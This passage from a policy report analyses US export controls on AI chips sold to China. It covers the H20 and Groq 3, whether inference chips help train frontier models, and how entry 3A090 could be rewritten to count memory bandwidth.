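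The H800 had followed the same pattern under the 2022 rule. The government's 2025 letters also limited memory bandwidth, and the card that followed, the RTX Pro 6000D, did not use HBM.

However, chip designers do not improve every specification that a rule leaves unrestricted. Nvidia designed the L20 and L2 to the same thresholds but gave neither HBM. HBM is expensive, so it is worth adding only if customers will pay for it. Regulators therefore need to know which kinds of performance buyers value, as well as which ones the rule omits.

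The episode does not show how much of the H20's success in 2024 was due to its bandwidth. Chinese companies could not legally buy anything better from Nvidia, and most had already built their systems on its software. The H20 was also cheaper to rent than the H800, by StepFun's figures. Heim said Huawei's chips overheated and were in short supply, which would have helped any available Nvidia product.

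The later collapse in sales doesn't show that the H20 was a poor chip. Customers had once ordered $16 billion worth, but Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in a quarter in late 2025, even though the chip's bandwidth was no lower. Politics had changed, and the better H200 ran into similar difficulties a year later.

The episode also doesn't prove that a bandwidth limit in 3A090 would have kept this kind of computing power out of China. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China. A wider definition would have required a licence for the H20 from the start, but the government could still have granted one, as it did for the H200, which is well above the main threshold.

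## Can inference chips help to build frontier models?

Inference chips can help to build frontier models if they are programmable and enough of them can be linked to hold a large model. Chips such as Nvidia's H20 train models slowly, but developers now spend much of their training time having models generate text, which the H20 does well. A lighter rule for inference chips would rest on the assumption that they add little to dangerous capability. That assumption is safe for a chip that can run only one small model, but not for most other inference chips.

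### What training needs that inference does not

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, developers improve its performance on particular tasks, often with reinforcement learning. Both stages change the model's weights, which requires several things from the hardware that inference does not.

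To train a model, a chip has to calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Each matrix multiplication going forward through the model requires two more going backward, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for inference. A programmable inference chip can do this extra work because it is also matrix multiplication. But training processes many tokens at once, as prefill does, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can train. An H20 can train at only about 15% of an H100's speed.

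Training also takes far more memory than running a model. A common recipe uses 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for the optimiser, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight. Running the model at 8 bits takes one byte per weight. During training, the chip must also keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. Developers can discard and recompute them, but this takes up to a third more arithmetic.

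The table applies these figures to a model with 70 billion weights, leaving out activations and key-value caches. The table includes Google's TPU 8i, an inference chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to run the model | Chips needed to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 1 | 4 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 216 GB | 1 | 6 |
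| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 1 | 12 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB (SRAM) | 2 | 26 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB (SRAM) | 140 | 2,240 |

Most chips that have only SRAM have too little memory to make training practical. Training on the Groq 3 would require almost nine racks of 256 chips, not counting the memory needed for activations. Cerebras avoids the problem by keeping the weights in external memory and streaming them onto the chip. It sold its processors for training before it turned to inference.

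Low numerical precision is less of a barrier to training than it used to be. Each training update changes a weight by a tiny amount, which an 8-bit number may be too coarse to record, so developers usually multiply in 16 bits and keep a more precise copy of the weights in 32. Glenn Lockwood's reference page *Maia 200* says the chip can do matrix multiplication only in 8, 6 or 4 bits and handles longer numbers in a separate vector unit. That limit would once have ruled out serious training, but *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes pretraining in a 4-bit format.

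The chips in a training cluster also have to combine their gradients at every step, which requires fast links. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a pretraining cluster with 480 working Nvidia B200s. Each GPU has a 1.8-terabyte-per-second link to the others in its server, and each server has 400 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth. Many inference chips have comparable links because large models must be spread over several chips even to run. Microsoft's *Maia 200* provides 2.8 terabytes per second per chip, in clusters of up to 6,144 chips. The H20's links carry 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's 400 (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, *RollArt*, 2025).

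Training software must generate the backward pass and divide the work among many chips. A company can add this software after the chips are sold, so the lack of it is not a lasting barrier. Vahdat says that the TPU 8i and its training counterpart, the TPU 8t, "can run various workloads", and both support MaxText, Google's library for training language models. The two differ mainly in scale. A TPU 8t system connects 9,600 chips, while the TPU 8i layout that Google illustrates connects 1,152.

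A transformer-only chip can train models if its designer included circuits for the backward pass, but a single-model chip cannot, because its weights can't be rewritten. The owner of a Taalas HC1 could at most tune an adapter on it by trying small random changes and keeping those that improved the answers. This would be slow and would not change the underlying model.

### Training on chips sold for inference

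Engineers have trained models on H20s. In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 88 H20s for reinforcement learning, including the weight updates, on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Each token of training cost about 3.1 times as much as on an H800. They also found that five H20s, with about the same combined peak arithmetic as one H800, could not match it in training because the work scaled poorly across so many chips.

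The evidence for larger models is thinner. IFP based its claim about Tencent's Hunyuan-Large partly on a code repository that mentions H20s, but the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already pretrained model. Tencent may have used H20s only for that. IFP also says that DeepSeek largely trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s and H20s, but DeepSeek says it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Neither case establishes that anyone has pretrained a frontier model on H20s.

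A large enough stock of slow chips could still build a frontier model. The million H20s that IFP estimated were in China by April 2025 have the peak arithmetic of about 150,000 H100s. IFP estimates that training Hunyuan-Large took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If a company could link 100,000 H20s and use 40% of their peak, it would finish that run in about a week. The scaling problem that Yan and colleagues had with far fewer chips suggests that the run would actually take longer, but still be practical for a determined buyer.

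### How much of reinforcement learning is inference?

Two of the largest chip designers already market inference chips for model development. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the TPU 8i as "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning". Microsoft says its Superintelligence team will use Maia 200 for synthetic data and reinforcement learning to improve its next in-house models.

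A common method of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization, compares the score of each attempt with the scores of the model's other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The training chips then adjust the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If every attempt in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the compute used to generate the group. Each update changes the model slightly, so it has to keep generating new attempts throughout training.

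*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took 49% of reinforcement learning time for ordinary answers and 58% for long chains of reasoning. Earlier studies it surveys found about 70%, 85% and over 90%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion weights, and *BatchGen* (2026) reports 60% to 80%. According to *SortedRL* (2026), generation can take 70% of the computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens, mainly because HBM bandwidth limits its speed.

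These percentages include some idle time. In one *EfficientRollout* test, 99% of the answers finished within about 30 seconds but the last took 123 seconds, and most of the hardware was idle in between. Even so, counting operations would understate generation's share of the time. Generation takes two operations per weight for each token and the update takes six, so generation is only about a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer uses every token once. It takes most of the time because decode is usually memory-bound.

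Developers divide their hardware accordingly, and increasingly run generation and weight updates at the same time on separate chips, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes. For a model with 32 billion weights, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using 20 servers for generation and eight for weight updates. The 7-billion-weight version used seven servers for generation and two for updates, and the update servers were idle so often that generation used about 14 times as much computing as the updates did. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with 16 GPUs for generation and eight for weight updates.

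### A cluster of H20s and H800s

Yan and colleagues built a system that gives the two jobs to different chips. The H20s generate attempts continuously and send the finished ones to the H800s, which calculate the gradients and update the weights. Both sets of chips then pause while the H800s send the new weights to the H20s. The system limits how out of date an attempt can be, because a model learns less reliably from attempts by much older versions of itself.

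They compared this mixed cluster with 24 H800s doing both jobs. At the rental prices they used, $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, the mixed cluster's hourly cost matches that of eight H800s and 24 H20s.

| | 24 H800s | 8 H800s and 24 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Rental cost per hour | $126.72 | $86.64 |
| 1.5-billion-weight model, tokens/s | 18,400 | 17,900 |
| 7-billion-weight model, tokens/s | 5,980 | 6,000 |
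| 14-billion-weight model, tokens/s | 2,160 | 2,300 |

24 H20s replaced 16 H800s at about the same training speed and two-thirds of the cost. The H800 has been a controlled chip since October 2023, while the H20 is still not covered by entry 3A090. A laboratory short of controlled chips could therefore use H20s to get about three times as much of this kind of training from each controlled chip it has.

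Separating the two groups made weight transfers slower. The link between them carried only 1.5 gigabytes per second, so sending the largest model's weights took 113 seconds, compared with 26 on the H800 cluster. The models were also small, and the tasks were mathematical problems with long answers, which suit the H20. Yan and colleagues list the H800's memory bandwidth as 2 terabytes per second, while Gao and colleagues list 3.35. An H800 with the faster memory would narrow the gap in generation.

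Gao and colleagues, at Alibaba and a Hong Kong university, found that the H20 is less well suited to agent training. An agent reads the results of each action before it takes the next, so it does a lot of prefill. For one game with many turns, two H800s took as little as 53% of the time six H20s did, at about the same cost. On mathematical problems the H20s were faster, taking 49% to 79% of the H800s' time. In a test of software-engineering agents, generation took only 54% of each training step, and some of the rest went on starting the agents' environments.

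The best arrangement in Gao and colleagues' tests was again a mixture, with 32 H800s reserved for weight updates and 64 H800s and 24 H20s generating attempts. It was 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as an H800-only setup costing the same, and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as an H20-only setup. They also trained a model with hundreds of billions of weights on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five for generation to every one for updates, so separating the two tasks works at a commercial scale.

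Not every inference chip can join such a cluster. The generating chips and the training chips must calculate nearly the same probability for each token, or the mismatch will distort the update. Different number formats can cause a mismatch even when the weights are identical, although engineers can partly correct for it. A single-model chip would keep generating with the original weights after the first update. It could help only if the developer trained an adapter and loaded each new version of it onto the chip.

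### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

Inference chips can also produce training data outside a reinforcement-learning loop. Developers use existing models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions and practice problems, then filter out the bad examples and train on the rest. Somala's *Ban the H20* describes a cycle in which a reasoning model writes examples that improve a base model, which the developer then turns into a stronger reasoning model.

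Distillation is a related technique in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) concludes that even the attempts developers normally discard during reinforcement learning can be used to recover what the model learned. A country that controlled only the chips that update weights would therefore miss much of the work of building a frontier model.

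A chip with fixed weights is more useful for generating training examples than for reinforcement learning, because the model that writes the examples does not need to change. A model that grades answers does not need to change either. The HC1's small Llama model is too weak to improve a frontier model much, but a hardwired version of a strong open model could be a cheap source of training text.

Developers also use inference to evaluate models, running each new version through large sets of tests to decide which changes to keep. Scoring the attempts in reinforcement learning can require inference as well. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate scoring services that run code, check mathematics and use a language model to judge open-ended answers. Scoring may need little hardware. In one test by Gao and colleagues, the GPUs reserved for it were busy only 7.4% of the time.

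### More computation per answer, and more agents

Inference chips also affect what a finished model can do. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts at a problem and submit the best. Gholipour and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 as evidence that results improve steadily with more computation per answer. If a program can check the answers and the attempts are independent, the benefit of repetition is simple to calculate:

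chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Real attempts often repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The gain is greatest where success is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof or a working software exploit.

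More chips also allow more agents to work at once. In Ant Group's August 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each H20 served 32 requests at once and generated 703 tokens per second, or about 22 per request. At that rate, 100,000 H20s could keep 3.2 million agents generating text continuously. This estimate is generous because the test's contexts were short by the standards of agent work and other chips had processed the prompts. But agents spend part of their time waiting for tools, and a chip can serve other agents during that time.

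In *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, Hausenloy (2025) objected to the H20 mainly because it would let China serve more users and run many more agents, even if it did not help China build better models. Somala thought running more agents and building better models were connected, since agents can do AI research. More inference chips would let more agents look for better designs and training methods, and an early lead could grow. But the agents would also need training chips to test their ideas, so inference chips alone would not be enough.

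Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws and chip controls that treat the scale of pretraining as the source of capability become less effective when developers improve models in other ways. Caputo relied partly on reports that pretraining was reaching its limits, which other researchers disputed. His argument doesn't depend on those reports, because inference can add capability even while pretraining continues to improve models.

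### The case against restricting deployment

Most people use deployed models for ordinary commercial purposes, such as writing software, answering customers and drafting documents. A limit on inference chips restricts these uses along with the ones that worry governments. BIS accepted part of this argument when it exempted recommender systems in its November 2026 rule.

A limit may also do little to prevent the most dangerous uses. By Ant Group's figures, a thousand agents need only about 32 H20s for decode, and no realistic export rule could keep the number of chips in China that low. A government could give priority to agents doing hacking or weapons research, so a shortage of chips would affect businesses first.

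Restriction has a clearer cost, because American companies lose sales, as Nvidia did with the H20. Hausenloy doubts Nvidia's argument that restrictions also speed up Chinese chip development, because China has invested in the industry for two decades and would continue anyway. Somala estimates that a GPU one generation old may deliver 60% to 70% of a current one's inference performance, so a ban takes years to have its full effect. He sees this delay as a reason to act early, but it also means that a ban would achieve less in the short run, when its costs would be highest.

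These are good arguments against using chip controls to stop small-scale misuse. They are weaker when the danger depends on quantity, as with millions of agents or automated research. They also assume that a regulator can separate deployment from development, which is difficult with programmable chips. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers generate reinforcement-learning attempts with the same software they use to serve customers. A company could use its H20s to run a shopping assistant during the day and train its next model at night.

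### Which chips the assumption still fits

| Kind of chip | Can it train a large model? | Can it generate attempts for reinforcement learning? | Is it safe to assume little contribution to capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable, with HBM | Yes, though often slowly | Yes | No |
| Programmable, SRAM only | Rarely practical without external memory | Yes, in large groups | No |
| Transformer-only | Only with backward circuits | Yes, if its memory is large enough | No |
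| Single-model, strong model | No | Only with adapters | For training, but not for synthetic data or deployment |
| Single-model, small model | No | Only with adapters | Yes |

Programmable chips with slow memory are a borderline case. Meta's MTIA v2 reads its DRAM at 0.2 terabytes per second, so a single chip could generate only about three tokens per second for one user on a 70-billion-weight model. It would be a poor choice for running agents or generating long answers. But its peak arithmetic speed is higher than the H20's, so it might still be useful for training.

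How much a single-model chip can help to build frontier models depends more on the model than on the circuit. The HC1 runs an 8-billion-weight model that anyone can download and run on an ordinary GPU, so the chip adds speed but little capability. If a manufacturer built a model close to the frontier into a chip, its customers could run large numbers of capable agents, even though they could never train models on the chip.

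## Could the definition be rewritten to count memory bandwidth?

BIS could add memory bandwidth to entry 3A090 using definitions it has already written. It has controlled separately sold HBM by bandwidth since December 2024, and its January 2026 rule defines total DRAM bandwidth for finished chips. But that definition leaves out SRAM, so a limit based on it would cover Nvidia's H20 but wouldn't count the Groq 3's main strength, its SRAM bandwidth. Other definitions also have gaps, or cover chips that have little to do with AI.

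### The limits so far

| Date | What the government limited | Limit | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | HBM sold separately | more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre | decides coverage |
| April 2025 | the H20 and comparable chips | reported as 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 for links or 1,700 for the two together | requires a licence from companies that received a letter |
| January 2026 | chips that need a licence for China | TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | decides how BIS reviews an application |
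| November 2026 | chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | more than 12,000,000 TPP in total | requires a licence, with no bandwidth measure |

The 2024 control uses density, which is a memory product's bandwidth divided by the area of its package. A stack of HBM3 can deliver 819 GB/s from about 120 square millimetres, for a density of nearly 7. A fast GDDR7 chip delivers about 128 GB/s from a larger package, so its density is below 1. The threshold of 2 separates HBM from graphics memory by a wide margin. A supplier could bring that HBM3 stack below the threshold by using a larger package, but the package would have to be more than 400 square millimetres.

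The control on HBM does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. A 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, complained that the Biden administration had restricted the memory but not the H20.

The April 2025 licence requirement closed that gap for particular companies. According to Nvidia's description, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*, the requirement covers the H20 and any other circuit that matches the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the speed of a chip's links to other hardware. The government also restricted AMD's MI308, another chip for the Chinese market.

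Nvidia's wording suggests a limit at the H20's bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. Intel reportedly told its Chinese customers about much lower limits of 1,400 GB/s for DRAM, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. Nvidia's later products fit the lower figures. The RTX Pro 6000D, its replacement for the H20, had a reported memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. Nvidia also cut the bandwidth of the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China, from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s. This evidence is circumstantial, but Nvidia would have had little reason to stop at 1,398 GB/s if the limit were 4,000.

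The limit on the sum prevents a designer from approaching both separate limits at once. A chip with 1,390 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,090 GB/s of link bandwidth would pass the separate limits, but its total of 2,480 GB/s would far exceed the limit on the sum.

The reported figures do not limit a chip's memory capacity, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China* reported a rumour that Nvidia was planning an H20 with much less memory. Capacity and bandwidth often fall together, because removing a stack of HBM reduces both.

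Members of Congress proposed similar limits in legislation, such as the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Congress left the proposal out of the defence bill it passed that December. Unlike a letter, a statute would have applied to every chip company. But figures in a statute are harder to update unless Congress lets BIS change them.

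### A limit on coverage and a limit on review

The January 2026 rule contains the clearest definition of bandwidth, but it changes how BIS reviews licence applications, not which chips need a licence. BIS normally reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning it expects to refuse them. If a chip is below both of the rule's limits and the applicant meets the other conditions, BIS considers the application on its merits.

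Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) confirms that chips in paragraph .a still needed a licence after the change. To qualify for the easier review under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule, an applicant must also show that the exports will not delay American orders. The combined TPP of the chips it sends to China and Macau cannot exceed half the combined TPP of the same product it has shipped to customers in the United States. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so exports to a Chinese company's data centre in another country still face the presumption of denial.

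The limits closely match two existing products. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and a TPP of about 20,900, which is less than half a percent below the TPP limit. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the rule as "relatively narrowly tailored" to these chips.

The bandwidth limit has little effect on the inference chips now in use. Google's Ironwood and Microsoft's Maia 200 both exceed 6,500 GB/s, but their TPPs of roughly 37,000 and 40,000 already disqualify them. The limit would change the outcome only for a chip with modest computing power and very fast DRAM, and such a chip might not need a licence.

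An H20 with four stacks of HBM4, a newer generation of memory that delivers about 2,000 GB/s per stack, would have about 8,000 GB/s of bandwidth, well above the January limit. Its TPP would still be 2,368, so it would remain outside 3A090. A company that had received no letter could ship it to an ordinary commercial customer in China without submitting an application for BIS to review. The January limit therefore cannot fix the omission that Nvidia exploited with the H20.

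A law that borrowed the export definition, for example by requiring governance features in every 3A090 chip, would adopt the TPP and density thresholds but not the 6,500 GB/s limit.

### The Groq 3 under the January wording

Nvidia's Groq 3 has a TPP of 9,600, so it falls under paragraph .a and needs a licence for export to China. This is the right result for a powerful inference chip, but it depends entirely on the chip's arithmetic performance.

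At the review stage, the Groq 3's TPP of 9,600 is less than half the January limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts only the bandwidth between the chip and DRAM, whether the DRAM is inside or outside the chip's package. The Groq 3 gets its 150,000 GB/s from SRAM on the logic die. If BIS counted that bandwidth, the chip would have about 23 times the limit.

The Groq 3 might still fail another condition. In the rule's summary, BIS limits the easier review to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule in January, and Nvidia did not announce the Groq 3 until March. The amended regulations do not repeat that condition. They require the applicant to report how many units it has shipped to American customers, which Nvidia could do once deliveries had begun. BIS would probably apply the condition anyway, and it can refuse a licence in any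 case, but Nvidia could argue that the condition is not in the regulations.

Press reports in March and August 2026 linked the Groq chips to sales in China, and Nvidia denied the reports. A standard Groq 3 would need a licence for such a sale, but a version with lower arithmetic performance would be harder for the rules to cover.

Such a version could fall outside 3A090 altogether if Nvidia reduced the Groq 3's arithmetic to just under 200 trillion operations per second, which would bring its TPP below 1,600. At 190 trillion, the TPP would be 1,520. Decode for one user takes two operations per byte, so the reduced chip could still use 95,000 GB/s of its SRAM bandwidth, 24 times the H20's bandwidth. Neither TPP nor total DRAM bandwidth would reflect this.

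A buyer would still need 140 of these chips to run a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, and the links between them might limit the speed. Nvidia has not announced such a product, and it may not be worth making. But adding a DRAM limit to 3A090 would leave a large gap for SRAM designs.

### The November rule counts arithmetic alone

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not import. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion. In it, BIS decided that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, a view it repeated in 2014.

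The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. It still does not treat renting as an export. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

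Morrison Foerster explain that an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several buildings that it links and runs as one system. The rule also covers later changes. If a data centre starts with European customers and then rents the same chips to a Chinese company, the operator may need a licence even though the original export was legal.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them fit under the limit. The next table compares that number with the numbers for other chips and also lists their combined memory.

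| Chip | Number allowed | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Combined memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 757 | 2,500 | 61 |
| Nvidia H200 | 757 | 3,600 | 107 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 325 | 2,400 | 62 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 1,250 | 187,500 (SRAM) | 0.6 (SRAM) |

The H200s have over 40% more bandwidth than the H100s for the same TPP. The 1,250 Groq chips have about 74 times as much bandwidth as the H100s, and enough memory to hold a model with a trillion four-bit weights. The model would leave little room for users' key-value caches, so an operator would probably combine the Groq chips with other chips. Even so, the same TPP limit allows very different amounts of inference depending on the hardware.

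The limit restricts training more than inference. At 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput, 757 H100s would need about four and a half months to repeat the training run that IFP estimated for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. The same chips could in theory generate about 2.8 million tokens per second on a 70-billion-weight model, with 4,096 tokens of context per user. A Chinese company could therefore serve many users from a data centre too small to train a frontier model quickly.

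H20s are outside 3A090 and its related entries, so they do not trigger the requirement. A supplier can send any number of them to a data centre in, say, Norway without a licence under this rule, even if every customer there is Chinese. An operator with both H20s and H100s would need to check how BIS defines the aggregate that decides whether a shipment of H100s needs a licence. If H20s counted towards it, 5,067 of them would use up almost the whole allowance.

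The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows to each visitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, but it does not cover inference in general, so a company that rents H100s only to run a chatbot is still subject to the limit.

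The same H100 can run both recommender systems and language models, so a company such as ByteDance, which runs both, could switch its chips from one to the other by changing the software. The provision on later changes in use should cover this, but someone would have to notice the change.

### How designers respond to a new measure

A rewritten definition has to work even though companies will design chips to fall outside it. Nvidia had samples of the H20, L20 and L2 less than a month after BIS announced the October 2023 rule, according to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023).

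August Ning and David Wentzlaff, computer architects at Princeton University, studied this kind of response in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025). They simulated many accelerator designs within the export limits, varying features such as cache size and memory bandwidth, and estimated how fast each would run language models. Some of these designs generated tokens faster than Nvidia's A100, and Nvidia had already sold a real chip of this type, the H20. Ning and Wentzlaff suggested that regulators could limit particular chip features, including memory bandwidth, to reduce the harm to products such as gaming cards.

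The next table tests two possible measures on nine designs. One is a DRAM limit of 1,400 GB/s, the figure from the press reports. The other is an illustrative combined score:

score = TPP ÷ 4,800 + DRAM bandwidth in GB/s ÷ 1,400

A chip that scored 1 or more would be covered. BIS has not proposed this formula, and other weights would give different results.

| Chip | 3A090 today | DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | Combined score |
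|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | outside | covered | 3.4, covered |
| Nvidia L20 | outside | outside | 1.02, covered |
| Nvidia L2 | outside | outside | 0.5, outside |
| Meta MTIA v2 | covered | outside | 0.7, outside |
| AWS Inferentia2 | covered | outside | 1.2, covered |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | covered | outside | 2.0, covered |
| Groq 3 with reduced arithmetic (hypothetical) | outside | outside | 0.3, outside |
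| Nvidia RTX 5090 D V2 (gaming) | outside | outside | 1.9, covered |
| NEC Vector Engine 30 (scientific) | outside | covered | 1.8, covered |

### DRAM bandwidth

A limit on DRAM bandwidth is the simplest option and would have covered the H20. BIS would have to add it to the current thresholds instead of replacing them, because a DRAM bandwidth limit alone would remove the Groq 3 and Inferentia2 from control.

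Exporters could apply a memory bandwidth limit with little extra work. DRAM bandwidth is a standard figure on data sheets, and the January rule already requires an independent American laboratory to confirm it before a chip is exported to China. The laboratory, which can test a sample from each batch, also checks the chip's TPP, link bandwidth and the capacity of the DRAM in its package.

The limit would wrongly cover some processors for scientific simulation, because weather models and similar programs also spend much of their time reading memory. NEC's Vector Engine 30, a Japanese processor designed for such work, has 2,450 GB/s of bandwidth but a TPP of only about 300. A minimum TPP of 1,000, for example, would exclude it and still cover the H20. But a decode chip can also work with little arithmetic capacity, so a high minimum would exempt some decode chips too.

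Designers could respond in several ways:

- They could stop just below the limit, as Nvidia apparently did at 1,398 GB/s. Three such chips have more bandwidth than one H20, although the buyer has to link them.
- They could move weights from DRAM to SRAM.
- They could put DRAM behind a link to other hardware. The January definition excludes that bandwidth if the exporter counts it as interconnect bandwidth, which the rule requires applicants to report but does not limit.
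- They could build DRAM into the logic die itself. The definition refers to bandwidth between the chip and "DRAM ICs", so an exporter could argue that memory on the same die is not a separate circuit.

BIS could counter the first response with a density test, as it did for arithmetic in 2023. The H20 has 4.9 GB/s of memory bandwidth per square millimetre of its logic die. That figure would stay the same if a maker split the chip into three, each with a third of the die area and bandwidth. A limit on links between chips, like the one reported in 2025, would also make it harder to combine small chips, but neither measure would close the gap for SRAM.

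### All memory bandwidth

Counting SRAM as well would catch the Groq 3, its hypothetical reduced version and Cerebras's processor. But every modern processor contains SRAM and reads it very quickly.

A server processor with 192 cores, each able to read 128 bytes from its nearest cache per clock cycle, has a total cache bandwidth of about 74,000 GB/s at three billion cycles per second. Groq's first-generation chip has 80,000 GB/s, so a bandwidth limit low enough to catch it with any margin would also catch ordinary processors for web servers and databases. A minimum amount of SRAM wouldn't reliably separate them, because the Groq chip has 230 megabytes and large server processors can have more.

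BIS would also have to decide which memory to count. A processor has registers, several levels of cache and often shared buffers, and data passes through more than one of them. Adding their bandwidths together would count the same byte more than once. A better definition would count only the fastest memory that can hold a model's weights during decode. But a programmer can often choose where the weights go, so an exporter could recommend putting them in slower memory and classify the chip on that basis.

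Even a perfect count of memory bandwidth would miss hardwired chips such as Taalas's HC1, which does not read its main weights from memory. A strict limit on SRAM would also give designers a reason to do more arithmetic inside the memory, where it is unclear whether any data is being read.

### A combined score

A combined score adds several kinds of performance together, so being weak in just one of them does not exempt a chip. In the table, this score would bring in the H20 by a wide margin and drop Meta's MTIA v2, a recommendation chip with slow memory that now falls under the stricter paragraph .a. A rewritten definition could therefore remove some chips from control as well as add others.

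The same score covers the RTX 5090 D V2, a gaming card that is just under the separate limits for both arithmetic and bandwidth. BIS could keep the present exclusion for chips outside data centres, but gaming cards can also run language models in servers. The L20 scores 1.02, so whether it is covered depends on the exact weights in the formula, and there is no obvious scientific basis for treating 1,400 GB/s as equivalent to a TPP of 4,800.

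A designer would respond by finding the best mix of compute and bandwidth for a particular job. For decode, that could be a chip with a TPP of about 450 and 1,250 GB/s of bandwidth, which scores just under 1. This chip would have less than a third of the H20's bandwidth, so the buyer would be worse off. Under today's thresholds, extra DRAM bandwidth does not affect whether a chip is covered.

The reduced Groq 3 would still pass, because this score counts only DRAM. Including the bandwidth of links between chips might help. Chips that rely on SRAM hold so little data that a large model needs dozens or hundreds of them, and they must exchange results quickly. A limit on link bandwidth could therefore restrict these chips without defining SRAM bandwidth. It would also cover some networking and training hardware, so BIS would need to apply it only to processors with meaningful arithmetic capacity.

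### Measured inference speed

BIS could instead test how fast a chip runs a language model. Buyers want that speed, and the test would measure it whether it comes from HBM, SRAM or fixed circuits. The definition would then cover the H20 and the Groq 3, and would exclude NEC's scientific processor if that chip ran language models slowly.

How two chips compare depends heavily on the test. The H20 can beat the H100 when serving one user, but it is far slower when serving hundreds of users with short contexts. Changing the model can also reverse the ranking of two chips, as in StepFun's cost estimates for the H20 and H800.

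Software also changes the result. In Ant Group's test, speculative decoding made H20s about four times as fast for a single user. A maker could submit a chip with basic software, pass the test and release better software after the sale. If BIS required the best software available, the same chip might become controlled a year later because its software had improved.

Some chips would be hard to test. One Groq 3 cannot hold a useful language model, so a laboratory would have to test a rack and decide how much of the rack's speed to attribute to each chip. The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, so BIS could not test it with another reference model. Foundries would also have difficulty, because they have to classify a design before anyone has a finished chip to measure.

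A calculated speed would avoid several of these difficulties. BIS could choose a reference model and batch size, then use a chip's peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth to calculate its maximum speed. Exporters could do this calculation from a chip's design, and later software would not change the result. But they would still need a rule for SRAM and for constants in circuits, and designers would optimize chips for the reference model. BIS might reduce that last problem by using several models and taking the highest result, as it already does with number formats when it calculates TPP.

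### Declared use

The last option is to ignore bandwidth and base the control on the buyer's intended use. The recommender exemption and the older control on chips for supercomputers both work this way. In principle this is the most precise approach, because it can treat a shopping site and a weapons laboratory differently when they buy the same chip. It can also be applied to new designs without new thresholds.

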